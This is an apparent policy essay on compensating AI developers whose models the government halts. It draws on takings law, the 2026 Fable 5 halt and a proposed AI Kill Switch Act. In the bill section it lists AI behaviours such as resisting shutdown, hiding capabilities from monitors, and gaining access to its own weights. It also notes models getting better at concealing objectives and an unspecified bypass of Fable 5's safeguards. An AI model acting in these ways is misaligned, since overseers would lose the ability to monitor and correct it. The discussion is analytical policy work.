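### A customer's lawsuit and Anthropic's restraint

Anthropic responded to the June order by negotiating. One of its customers went to court.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have excluded them even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Legion sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June.

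Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The reported requests did not include money. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the competitive position it was losing.

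A company seeking an injunction has to argue this way, because courts normally grant one only where money would be an inadequate remedy. The argument could weaken a later claim for compensation, since the company would have to put a figure on a loss it had called irreparable.

Legion also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Such a right could help a customer who did sue for money, because the Takings Clause protects contract rights. But the government addressed its order to Anthropic, and Legion suffered only because it depended on Anthropic's product.

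It is unclear how the suit ended. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, so there was no longer an order to cancel. Courts usually dismiss a case at that point, although they may continue if the government could easily repeat what it did. Lifting the order would not have ended a claim for money, because the losses had already happened.

Anthropic does not appear to have asked for compensation. Neither of its two statements about the order mentions any. The company had good reason to avoid a dispute because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the sale. Anthropic still has time to sue, since claimants generally have six years to file in the Court of Federal Claims.

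When the controls ended, Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, assign staff to work with government testers and provide "a significant compute allocation" for their research. If officials had demanded that computing power as a condition of lifting the order, Anthropic would have given up something of value to the government, as the payers in the exaction cases did. But Anthropic presented the commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals.

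### What the halt cost and what investors learned

Anthropic has not published a figure for its losses in June. The closest substitute is an estimate of the halt's effects that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made on 18 June, while the models were still down. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central estimate of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion. Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order did not cover.

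Customers could use those older models instead, at about half the price of Fable 5 per unit of text, so cheaper sales probably replaced some of the lost ones.

FutureSearch changed its forecast more for the bad outcomes. It cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also lowered the bottom of its range for the company's market value 90 days after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November 2026, about four weeks before the central date in the June forecast.

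These numbers are one forecaster's expectations, not losses that Anthropic suffered, and a court would want evidence of actual sales. But they suggest that when the government briefly halts a new product, most of the financial damage may come from investors concluding that it could do so again.

Anthropic told investors much the same. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, says the company warned that actions like the June restrictions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm" however they ended. Anthropic also warned of possible "material revenue losses", but was referring to February's Pentagon dispute.

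Anthropic filed the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In it, the company warned that its views on AI safety might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the filing also covers a seizure. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the filing's political risks, while *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that the filing may omit the danger that the government takes control cheaply. Anthropic has two special classes of stock that carry no right to profits. One carries the right to elect most of the board, and the other, a single share, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

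Porcaro argues that the government could seize only these controlling shares and might owe far less than the company's target valuation of $1.4 trillion. He concedes that the approach would be novel and that a court might be sceptical. The government's AIG stock carried both votes and a claim on the company's value, so nobody had to value control separately.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Commerce had to stretch an export law because Congress had not given officials a clear general power to halt an AI model. Anthropic itself said during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

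On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the order, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a general power to issue such orders, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). OpenAI had just disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving its own models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to the text dated 13 July that Lieu's office published. It applies to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

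The revenue test might not cover a new product. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because it did not exist. If a court read the $500 million as revenue from the particular model, the Secretary could not have used the power against Fable 5 in June 2026. The sponsors probably meant revenue from large AI systems in general, and the Secretary could update the definition by rule.

Covered companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. Before the Secretary could order them to do any of this, a "covered incident" must have occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

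- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

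Only the second kind requires that someone has been harmed, so the bill would let the Secretary act on early warning signs. A broad reading of "a goal that is not a goal intended" might also cover fairly ordinary malfunctions.

However, the incident must already have happened. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more preventive than the bill's text. A credible risk appears in the bill only as a reason for companies to be able to slow or restrict their systems in stages.

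The Act would probably not have authorised the June halt. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but the model did not resist a shutdown or pursue a goal of its own, and neither side reported deaths or large losses. Officials worried about what attackers might do with it in future.

A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during that process. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so losses could keep growing for as long as the case lasted.

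A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Anthropic's forecast revenue of $93 billion a year is about $255 million a day, so a developer of that size might lose more by shutting down its main products than by paying the fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company could less easily treat defying a court order as a business expense.

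The bill has no provision for compensating a company that obeys or for protecting it from customers who sue over the interruption. It also gives the government no immunity from claims. A developer that wanted compensation would still have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Its claim would probably be for a taking, because the bill would make it harder to argue that officials had lacked authority.

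The bill largely excludes training runs, because a model still in training has no outside users and the listed powers mostly concern answering questions and giving people access. A company that already sells one covered system might receive an order about another that it uses only internally, but the wording leaves this doubtful. A developer that had not offered any system to others would not be covered, even if its experiments were dangerous.

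Another bill introduced the same day would go further in this respect. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill would provide for federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of advanced AI, and is pending in committee.

Lieu argued on 6 August that unauthorised hacking by AI systems had made it urgent to pass his bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and could add a rule on compensation.

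## The case for paying a halted firm

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could shut down a business that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a day and leave its owners with the whole loss. Some scholars argue that the government should pay when it sacrifices private property in an emergency, partly because that is fairer and partly because officials may act too readily if the government owes nothing.

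### Sharing the cost of public safety

The fairness argument usually starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a dispute over unfinished navy boats. The Rice Shipbuilding Corporation had agreed to build eleven boats but defaulted, and the government used a clause in the contract to take over ten hulls and the leftover materials. Rice had not paid its suppliers, who held liens under Maine law that entitled them to recover their money from the boats and materials. But once the government owned the boats, sovereign immunity prevented the suppliers from enforcing those liens.

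The government argued that it had not taken anything from the suppliers, because their loss was only a side effect of its immunity. But Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion found a taking, because the suppliers had something of value before the transfer and nothing afterwards, and the government had gained from their loss. He concluded with the principle that the government should not force "some people alone to bear public burdens" that in fairness belong to everyone. Three justices dissented because they thought that making the government pay for the effects of its immunity would in practice cancel the immunity.

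The suppliers' liens remained legally valid but were useless. A developer under a halt order similarly still owns its model but cannot run it. The comparison is imperfect because the government gained boats free of the suppliers' claims in the navy case, whereas a halt order may make the public safer but brings the government no asset. The Court also distinguished the suppliers' loss from losses that merely follow from a valid regulation, and it cited the wartime gold mine case as one of many that show how hard that line is to draw.

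The *Armstrong* principle also does not specify which burdens the public should bear. Merrill (2025), in *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, lists many losses that governments impose without paying, including taxes, fines, zoning, the seizure of spoiled food and approval requirements for new drugs. He argues that the Constitution requires payment only when the government takes property to use as a building block in a public project, such as a road. On his reading, a halted developer would have no constitutional claim, because officials would not be using its model for anything.

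Merrill's theory concerns what the Constitution requires, so Congress could still choose to pay. One reason to pay is that a halt can apply to a single firm, as it did in June 2026, whereas every company must get approval before selling a new drug.

Governments have often refused to pay, arguing that they acted in an emergency. Lee (2015), in *Emergency Takings*, finds the law puzzling. If officials seize property and use it to fight a disaster, the government must pay for it. If they destroy the property instead, courts have repeatedly held that the government owes nothing, even though the owner loses just as much. During the Great New York Fire of 1835, the mayor had several warehouses demolished to stop the flames. A state law compensated the owners of the buildings but not the merchants whose goods were inside, and a long series of lawsuits followed.

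Lee answers that even when an emergency makes it necessary to destroy property, it may not be necessary to leave the owner unpaid. The danger from a fire justifies acting without the owner's consent, but refusing payment needs a separate justification, such as a community's inability to afford it. Even then, Lee thinks the government should pay part of the loss. He also rejects the assumption that compensation is always a remedy for wrongdoing, so officials could pay a developer without admitting that they were wrong to halt it.

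This reasoning suits AI well, because officials can issue an order on a Friday evening and pay compensation a year later. FutureSearch forecast that Anthropic's sales would reach an annual rate of $93 billion in May 2027. Three weeks of sales at that rate would come to about $5.4 billion, which the federal government could afford. Compensating every leading developer for an indefinite halt would be much harder to afford. Anthropic alone was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so partial payment might be the most that owners could reasonably expect.

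### What officials do when a halt costs them nothing

Economists use the term fiscal illusion for officials' tendency to ignore costs that fall outside their own budget. Suppose officials expect a halt to prevent $1 billion of harm and to cost the developer $3 billion. If they do not have to compensate the developer, they may consider only the benefit and order the halt. A duty to pay gives them a reason to look for a cheaper measure, such as blocking one dangerous technique. They would still have reason to pay for a halt expected to prevent $10 billion of harm, so in theory the duty discourages only halts that cost more than the harm they prevent.

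*Making Government Pay*, a 2000 article by the law professor Daryl Levinson, disputes this reasoning. Having to pay damages influences a company because its managers care about profits, but a government has no profits to lose and passes the bill to taxpayers, while its officials care mainly about votes. Halting an unpopular AI company might win officials more votes than paying compensation would lose them. Large developers can also put pressure on officials by lobbying, whether or not the government owes them money. Payment might make halts more common by giving developers less reason to object.

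Rosenthal (2007), in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, agrees that governments respond mainly to politics but reaches the opposite conclusion. Money paid to a successful claimant can't be spent on things voters want, so paying damages hurts a government politically. He points out that legislatures consistently pass laws protecting their governments from damages claims, which they would have little reason to do if paying did them no harm. This is good evidence that legislators dislike paying damages, but weaker evidence about how liability affects an agency official who has to decide within hours whether a model is too dangerous to leave running.

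Rosenthal thinks the incentive is especially strong for takings. When a government condemns land, it can get the land appraised and generally has to pay at the time, so officials know the price before they commit. He considers ordinary damages claims a weaker restraint because their cost is hard to predict. A halted developer's claim would have the same weakness, since the amount would be uncertain. The claim might also take years, and the officials who issued the order might have left by the time the government paid.

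Officials who order a halt might not be spending their own agency's money. The economist William Fischel has argued that cities condemn land too freely when federal grants cover the cost. Rosenthal replies that members of Congress still feel the loss, because they could have spent the grant on something else. But in a halt, an agency gives the order, while politicians set the budgets. A standing Treasury fund normally pays court judgments against the United States, so the agency might never have to pay the compensation itself. The incentive argument therefore supports charging the agency directly and soon more than it supports the existing right to sue.

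A right to compensation can also matter because courts are reluctant to interfere during a crisis. *Judicial Review and Financial Crises, redux*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that injunctions against emergency action will almost certainly fail while the crisis lasts, but that damages suits can go ahead afterwards. Lawyers call this replacing a property rule, under which an owner can refuse to give something up, with a liability rule, under which others may take it if they pay. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, and for a halt that short, a claim for money may be a court's only chance to examine what officials did.

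### Eric Posner and the terms of the AIG rescue

The law professor Eric Posner makes a similar case for restraining officials who rescue failing firms. In *Last Resort* (2018), he argues that agencies abused their power during the financial crisis, even though the rescues served the public interest. A quarter of the book concerns AIG, according to Library Journal's review. Posner thinks the government violated the Constitution when it took a large share of the company in return for a loan.

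Posner had worked for the plaintiff in the AIG case, Starr International, which the review describes as his "former client". He had already disclosed this work in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner 2016), which takes no position on AIG's claims. His account of the case is best read as an advocate's, but his general argument about emergency powers does not depend on who was right about AIG.

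He expects future crises to require rescues, and wants Congress to give agencies the powers they need while preventing misuse. Casey and Posner compare rescues to policing. An officer can decide not to help someone chase a bicycle thief, but an officer who does help still cannot search a house without a warrant. In the same way, the government could be free to refuse a rescue and still have to follow rules about the terms it demands.

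Those rules matter because a failing firm usually cannot get help elsewhere. Casey and Posner warn that this gives the government leverage it can abuse, and they list unequal treatment of similar firms among the main criticisms of past rescues. They also argue that the government should not aim to make money. A rescue that loses the government $5 billion but prevents $100 billion of losses is a good one. So the government's profit of at least $17.6 billion on AIG's shares does not show that the terms were justified.

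AIG's shareholders would probably have had nothing without the government's loan, so their complaint was really that the government kept too much of what the rescue saved. A halted AI developer has a simpler grievance, because it had a working business until the order arrived.

Posner's concern about leverage also applies to halts. Officials who can keep a product off the market without the government paying compensation can demand concessions before they let it return. The commitments Anthropic made when the June controls ended do not prove coercion. Still, if the government owed the developer money for every day of a halt, officials would have less to gain by prolonging one to bargain.

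A reviewer for the IMF's magazine complained that Posner spends much of the book showing that the 2008 rescues were illegal and leaves little room for designing better legal tools. Readers who accept his case for restraining officials would still need to look elsewhere for a way to decide how much to pay a halted firm.

### Developers that have broken no rule

An AI developer could lose its main product without having done anything wrong. The four kinds of incident in the AI Kill Switch Act all concern what an AI system does, and none requires officials to show that the developer was careless or broke a law. A developer that tested its model thoroughly could receive the same order as one that ignored warnings from its own staff.

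The evidence for a halt may also be thin or secret, as Anthropic complained in June. Secrecy can be reasonable, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the danger was real. If the agency had to pay, officials would have a reason to check the evidence carefully even when nobody else could see it.

A duty to pay would, by itself, cover reckless developers as well as careful ones. Critics also worry about moral hazard, because a developer that expects compensation may take less care. Supporters can partly answer this objection by excluding firms that ignored known dangers, but someone would have to decide which firms those were.

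The prospect of a total loss also gives developers a reason to hide problems. Three of the bill's four kinds of incident can occur without visible harm. If a model concealed its actions from a monitoring system, for example, the developer might be the only one to notice.

Suppose a halt would cost the developer $5 billion and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an incident it hides. Reporting the incident would certainly cost the developer $5 billion, while hiding it would have an expected cost of $1 billion, plus any penalty for concealment. If the government paid $4.5 billion to developers that reported promptly and nothing to those that hid incidents, reporting would cost $500 million, less than hiding. Governments use similar reasoning when they pay farmers for animals killed to stop a disease.

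The case for paying is weaker if lost sales are only a small part of the damage, as FutureSearch's forecasts for Anthropic suggested. Investors may fear another halt, and the developer may fall behind competitors and permanently lose customers. A developer compensated only for lost sales would still have those reasons for secrecy.

Payment might do more to make firms obey an order once they receive it, since a large developer could lose far more by shutting down than by paying the bill's daily fine. Congress could narrow that gap by raising the fine or by compensating firms that comply, and compensation would not threaten to bankrupt smaller developers.

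### Few proposals to pay AI developers

Almost nobody has used these arguments to propose paying AI developers for stopping. Porcaro discusses what the government might owe Anthropic's owners if it seized controlling shares, which differs from compensating a company whose owners keep their shares but which cannot sell its product.

Some drafts of an international treaty to pause advanced AI would have governments gather AI chips into monitored sites. These drafts deal mainly with how to find the chips and detect cheating. If the US government took the chips, their owners would have a stronger legal claim than they would under a halt order, because the Supreme Court's raisin decision requires payment for movable goods that the government appropriates.

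The price would still be contentious. Buyers would pay much less for AI chips once a treaty banned their most profitable use, so compensation based on market value could be small if courts valued the chips after the ban. The government could instead offer to buy the chips before the ban at an agreed price. That would avoid years of litigation, but owners who knew that the treaty depended on their chips could hold out for more.

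## The case against paying a halted firm

Supporters of compensation argue that officials took away the developer's lost income. Opponents reply that nobody has a right to run a dangerous system, and that investors who knew officials might step in have already allowed for that risk. Some economists add that compensation would encourage developers to build more of the systems that officials end up stopping.

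### No right to endanger other people

A landowner may farm a field or build on it, but may not use it to poison the neighbours' well. If officials stop the poisoning, the landowner loses no right that came with owning the field. By the same reasoning, an order to switch off a dangerous AI model takes away nothing the developer was entitled to. The size of the loss doesn't matter, because the profits came from a use the developer had no right to make.

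American courts often reason this way. In *Per Se Non-Takings*, Davidson and Mulvaney (2025) collect rulings that refuse compensation under a general rule, without weighing the owner's loss against the public's need. In some, the owner never had a right to the use in question, as when a regulation forbids something nuisance law already forbade. In others, such as emergency cases, courts accept that the owner lost something real but refuse compensation on policy grounds. Their examples include the abolition of slavery, when the law stopped recognising people as property and the former slaveholders received no compensation.

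The argument is strongest when the danger is clear. Officials can test a well for poison, but they often have to predict the danger of a new AI model, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much Fable 5 could help an attacker. If a halted model was harmless, the developer had a right to run it, and opponents of payment need another reason to make the developer bear the loss.

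### Compensation as free insurance

The economic argument against compensation applies regardless of who had a right to do what. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, found that fully compensating landowners is inefficient because it creates moral hazard. Suppose an owner wants to build a hotel where the government may later put a road. If the road comes, the government demolishes the hotel and the money spent on it is wasted. An owner who would be paid the hotel's full value can ignore that risk, while one who would get nothing has a reason to wait or build something cheaper. They found that paying nothing was efficient, provided that the government's decision did not depend on how owners used their land.

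The legal scholar Louis Kaplow applied similar reasoning to every kind of legal change. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other business uncertainty. When fuel prices rise or customers lose interest, a company normally bears the loss itself. It can weigh the risk beforehand, and its investors can spread their money among other companies. Kaplow thought markets would generally handle the risk of a new law better than government payments would.

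An invented example shows how this applies to AI. A training run costs $1 billion, and the resulting model will earn $1.6 billion if officials allow it. There is a 40% chance that officials will judge the model too dangerous and halt it after the developer has spent the money, in which case it earns nothing. Without compensation, the expected return is 60% of $1.6 billion, or $960 million. This is $40 million less than the run costs, so a sensible developer would not start the run.

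If the government compensates the developer for all its lost earnings, the developer receives $1.6 billion whether or not it is halted. It expects a profit of $600 million and goes ahead. But taxpayers can expect to pay $640 million, which is 40% of $1.6 billion, so the developer and the taxpayers together still lose $40 million on average. A much smaller payment would also change the decision, since the developer would break even with $100 million after a halt.

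Compensation also affects how careful the developer is. Suppose the developer could spend another $100 million on safety work that would cut the chance of a halt from 40% to 20%.

| Government pays after a halt | Developer's expected profit | Expected cost to taxpayers | Developer's expected profit if it does the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Loss of $40 million | $0 | $180 million |
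| The run's original cost, $1 billion | $360 million | $400 million | $380 million |
| All lost earnings, $1.6 billion | $600 million | $640 million | $500 million |

A developer that gets no compensation for a halt is $220 million better off if it does the safety work, which turns a bad investment into a good one. A fully compensated developer would lose $100 million by doing the work, because it collects the same amount whether or not officials halt the run. A developer refunded only its original cost would gain $20 million from the work, which gives it a small reason to be careful.

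These figures assume that everyone knows what the model would have earned. In practice the developer would know far more than the government and would have reason to exaggerate. If it persuaded a court that the model would have earned $2 billion, it would do better from a halt than from finishing the run. *Economic Implications of Takings*, an older article in the Vermont Law Review, describes this problem in American farm policy, where compensation for regulation is normal and farmers misstate what they had expected and manoeuvre to be paid.

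Kaplow (2003) points out in *Transition Policy* that legal changes also produce winners. Anthropic's rivals may have gained customers while Fable 5 was off the market, and nobody proposed that they hand over any extra income. If the government paid developers when its decisions hurt them but never collected when they helped, the industry would have a one-sided bet at the public's expense.

### What changes if halts are mistaken

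Adler explains in *Legal Transitions* that Kaplow's argument against relief applies where the new rule is itself desirable. In the example, this means that every halted run deserved to be halted. Suppose instead that half the halts are mistakes, with officials stopping the 20% of runs that are dangerous and another 20% that are harmless. If officials made no mistakes, the expected return would be 80% of $1.6 billion, or $1.28 billion, and the run would be well worth its cost. But with these mistakes, a developer who won't be compensated expects only 60% of $1.6 billion, or $0.96 billion, and declines, so the public loses a useful product.

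Even if the government paid for mistaken halts, customers would still go without the harmless models that officials had stopped. If officials made as many mistakes as before, the halts would still do more harm than good overall. On efficiency grounds, then, compensation helps only if it leads officials to make fewer mistakes, and scholars disagree about whether it would. Someone who thinks it unfair to leave an innocent developer with the loss has a separate reason to support payment.

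AI also fails to meet the 1984 result's condition that the government's decision be independent of the investor's choices, since officials would halt a model because of how its developer had built it. Blume and colleagues found that when investors can influence the decision, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is efficient in general. A developer that expected no compensation might, for example, hurry to get hospitals and banks to depend on its model so that officials would hesitate to switch it off.

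Later economists have questioned whether compensation distorts investment. In *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, Miceli (2007) built a model in which the compensation rule has no effect on how much landowners invest. But the landowners in his model also authorise how much land the government acquires. An AI developer does not authorise halt orders, and other taxpayers would fund most of its compensation, so the original worry about moral hazard seems to fit its case better.

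A possible compromise comes from accident law, where people who carelessly contribute to their own injuries may recover less or nothing. *Not Just Compensation* proposes a similar rule for takings: owners who overdevelop their property get no compensation. Officials would still have to pay careful owners, so they could not ignore the cost of their decisions. With AI, the developer and the government would often disagree about what counts as overdevelopment.

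### Whether investors saw a halt coming

Investors can allow for a halt only if they have some idea how likely it is. Kaplow argues in a 2003 article that investors should expect the law to change, because it often does and because legislatures and regulators exist partly to change it. A student choosing medical school, for example, is betting on future decisions about taxes, health insurance, immigration and malpractice law. Kaplow also thinks it is circular to say that owners deserve payment because they relied on the existing rules, since what they could reasonably rely on depends on whether the law promises to pay when the rules change.

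Some analysts took a similar view of the June 2026 halt. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud computing industry, said that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected the government to intervene (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). He also predicted that Anthropic and the administration would make up within 48 hours, but the restrictions lasted 18 days.

Linthicum also warned of a "chilling effect" that might make developers such as OpenAI hesitate to release new models. In the economic model, that hesitation is desirable if the new releases are dangerous but wasteful otherwise. Roytburg reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter describing what Fable 5 had done as normal for any model designed to write secure code. If they were right, the June order may have discouraged useful work.

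The halt was a problem for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and Semafor remarked that shares are hard to sell at such a price when a key product is off the market. On 18 June FutureSearch estimated an 85% chance that Anthropic would have a model of Fable 5's class on the market in May 2027. It also raised its estimate of the chance of a lasting conflict with the government, in which the best models stayed under restrictions, from 10% to 22%.

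Forecasters could therefore estimate the risk within days, but they did so after the government had acted. The headline of a Weiss Ratings investor newsletter, *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, suggests that the market had overlooked the risk. That is weak evidence about what large investors knew, though the June order was the first of its kind, so they may have overlooked it. Kaplow's supporters can answer that investors need only a rough idea of the overall risk, just as people insure their houses against fire without knowing what will start one.

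By November Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 45% more than in May, even though it had warned buyers in its prospectus that restrictions like June's could happen again. If the warning lowered the share price, those buyers have already been compensated for the risk, and paying them after another halt would compensate them twice. Nobody can tell how large any discount was, because the company was also growing quickly. People who invested years earlier had much less warning.

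The argument from foresight also has limits. If a government often seized property, investors would expect it and pay less for anything it might seize, but that would not make the seizures fair. Foresight counts against compensation mainly when officials also had a good reason to act.

### Developers that create the danger and warn about it

An AI developer creates the danger that officials act against, unlike a landowner who happens to be in the path of a new road. Some developers also describe that danger in public. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, Nolan reports, describes its models as getting better at concealing their objectives from safety researchers. The section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

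Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger considerably. Still, a company that has published even brief warnings can hardly claim it never imagined officials would stop one of its models. Porcaro thinks the industry may have only itself to blame if the government one day believes its warnings and seizes a company. But courts and legislators should be careful about holding such statements against a developer, because if a company lost compensation over its honest warnings, other companies would publish fewer of them.

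A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that the AI was defective. If the government also compensated halted developers, a company that would have owed damages for a catastrophe would instead receive money because officials stopped its AI just in time. Opponents of compensation can fairly call this perverse, although it would give the company a strong reason to welcome a halt.

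Compensating a halted firm could be enormously expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. During a long halt, the company might still owe much of that money while earning far less. A government that promised to cover such losses would in effect guarantee the industry's contracts, and developers and their suppliers could then sign larger ones. The size of the bill gives the public a good reason not to promise full payment beforehand, though it does not prove that the owners deserve nothing, since their loss would be just as large.

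### Amodei's support for a power to block models

On 10 June 2026, two days before the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law letting officials stop companies from releasing dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares advanced AI to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. He wants the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessments show unacceptable risks. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. He said in an interview that the government should use the power "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

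Amodei does not mention compensation for a developer whose model the government blocks. When he discusses who should pay for AI's effects, he mostly looks to the companies. He suggests that taxes on them could help support people who lose their jobs, and that they should cover any increases in electricity prices caused by their data centres. The longer *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, lists fines, bans on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Its enforcement section contains nothing about paying developers.

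Anthropic did not give up any claim to compensation by leaving the subject out of its framework. But a company that asked for such a power without asking for compensation would struggle to argue that the government's use of it was an unfair surprise. Other developers made no such request. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. The framework would at least exempt small competitors, because it covers only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

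Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under one option in the framework, the agency would have to go to court to impose a restriction, and any emergency measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer. The June order came by letter, without a court's approval, after a warning from Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and also sells rival models. Rozenshtein doubts that Amodei had this in mind, so Amodei's essay is poor evidence that Anthropic had accepted the risk of losing money this way.

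## The case for payment rules fixed in advance

Full compensation gives developers less reason to be careful, while no compensation lets officials halt a model without considering what its owner loses. The government could instead pay for some halts and not others, under a rule that legislators write before any emergency. The rule can influence developers and officials only if they know about it when they decide what to build and what to stop.

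### Paying only for unjustified halts

The economists Miceli and Segerson (1994) proposed such a rule for land in *Regulatory Takings*. The government would pay the owner in full if a restriction was inefficient, meaning that it cost the owner more than it benefited the public. Otherwise, the government would pay nothing.

In the earlier example of a training run that would produce a model worth $1.6 billion, suppose that officials care only about the harm they avoid and the bill they pay.

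| Harm the halt would avoid | If the government never pays | If it always pays in full | If it pays only for inefficient halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Officials halt the run and pay nothing | Officials let the run continue | Officials let the run continue |
| $3 billion | Officials halt the run and pay nothing | Officials halt the run and pay $1.6 billion | Officials halt the run and pay nothing |

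Officials who must pay $1.6 billion for an unjustified halt will stop the run only if doing so prevents at least $1.6 billion of harm. Paying in full for every halt leads to the same decisions, but taxpayers then insure the developer against justified halts too. Under Miceli and Segerson's rule, the developer bears its own loss when officials had good reason to act, so it still has an incentive to do safety work that makes a halt less likely.

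Miceli and Segerson (2011), in a later survey also called *Regulatory Takings*, point out that if everyone responds this way, the government never has to pay, which could save a large sum. They cite an estimate that compensating landowners for limits on developing wetlands could cost $350 billion to $400 billion in 1994 dollars, and raising that much in taxes would also damage the economy.

The rule also gives owners no reward for inflating the cost of a halt, because a court would compare the public benefit with what the business would have been worth if the owner had invested sensibly. Suppose the developer spends heavily to make hospitals depend on its model, so that a halt would cost it $2 billion instead of $1.6 billion. Officials who halt the model to avoid $1.8 billion of harm would still owe nothing, because the court would compare that harm with the $1.6 billion.

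The rule's main weakness is that a court has to judge afterwards how dangerous the model was. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, halting it avoided an expected $2 billion of harm and the government owes nothing. If the chance was 0.5%, the halt avoided an expected $1 billion of harm and the government owes $1.6 billion. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and a successful halt leaves no disaster for the court to examine. If courts often misjudge the danger, they will compensate some reckless developers and deny compensation to some careful ones.

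Miceli and Segerson (1998), in *Takings*, answer a similar objection, about how a court could know what an owner should have invested, by noting that negligence law already requires courts to make such calculations. But a court deciding whether a driver was careless can draw on long experience of road accidents, and nobody had comparable experience of AI models in June 2026. The halt avoided very little harm if Anthropic was right that other public models could do what Fable 5 did, since attackers could have used those instead, but it may have avoided a great deal if Sacks was right about a cyber weapon.

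Miceli and Segerson also suggested a version of the rule that depends on the owner's conduct, paying only owners who had invested efficiently. The economist Robert Innes later proposed a similar test for owners whose choices affect how much the public gains from a restriction. AI developers fit that description, since their safety work partly determines how dangerous a model is. A court would probably find it easier to check which tests a developer ran than to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

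### Payments for destroyed poultry

American poultry farmers are already covered by a scheme whose payments depend partly on their conduct. Officials order the owner to destroy the flock when a farm has highly pathogenic avian influenza, a form of bird flu that spreads quickly and kills most of the poultry it infects. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, then pays for the birds at their fair market value at the time of destruction.

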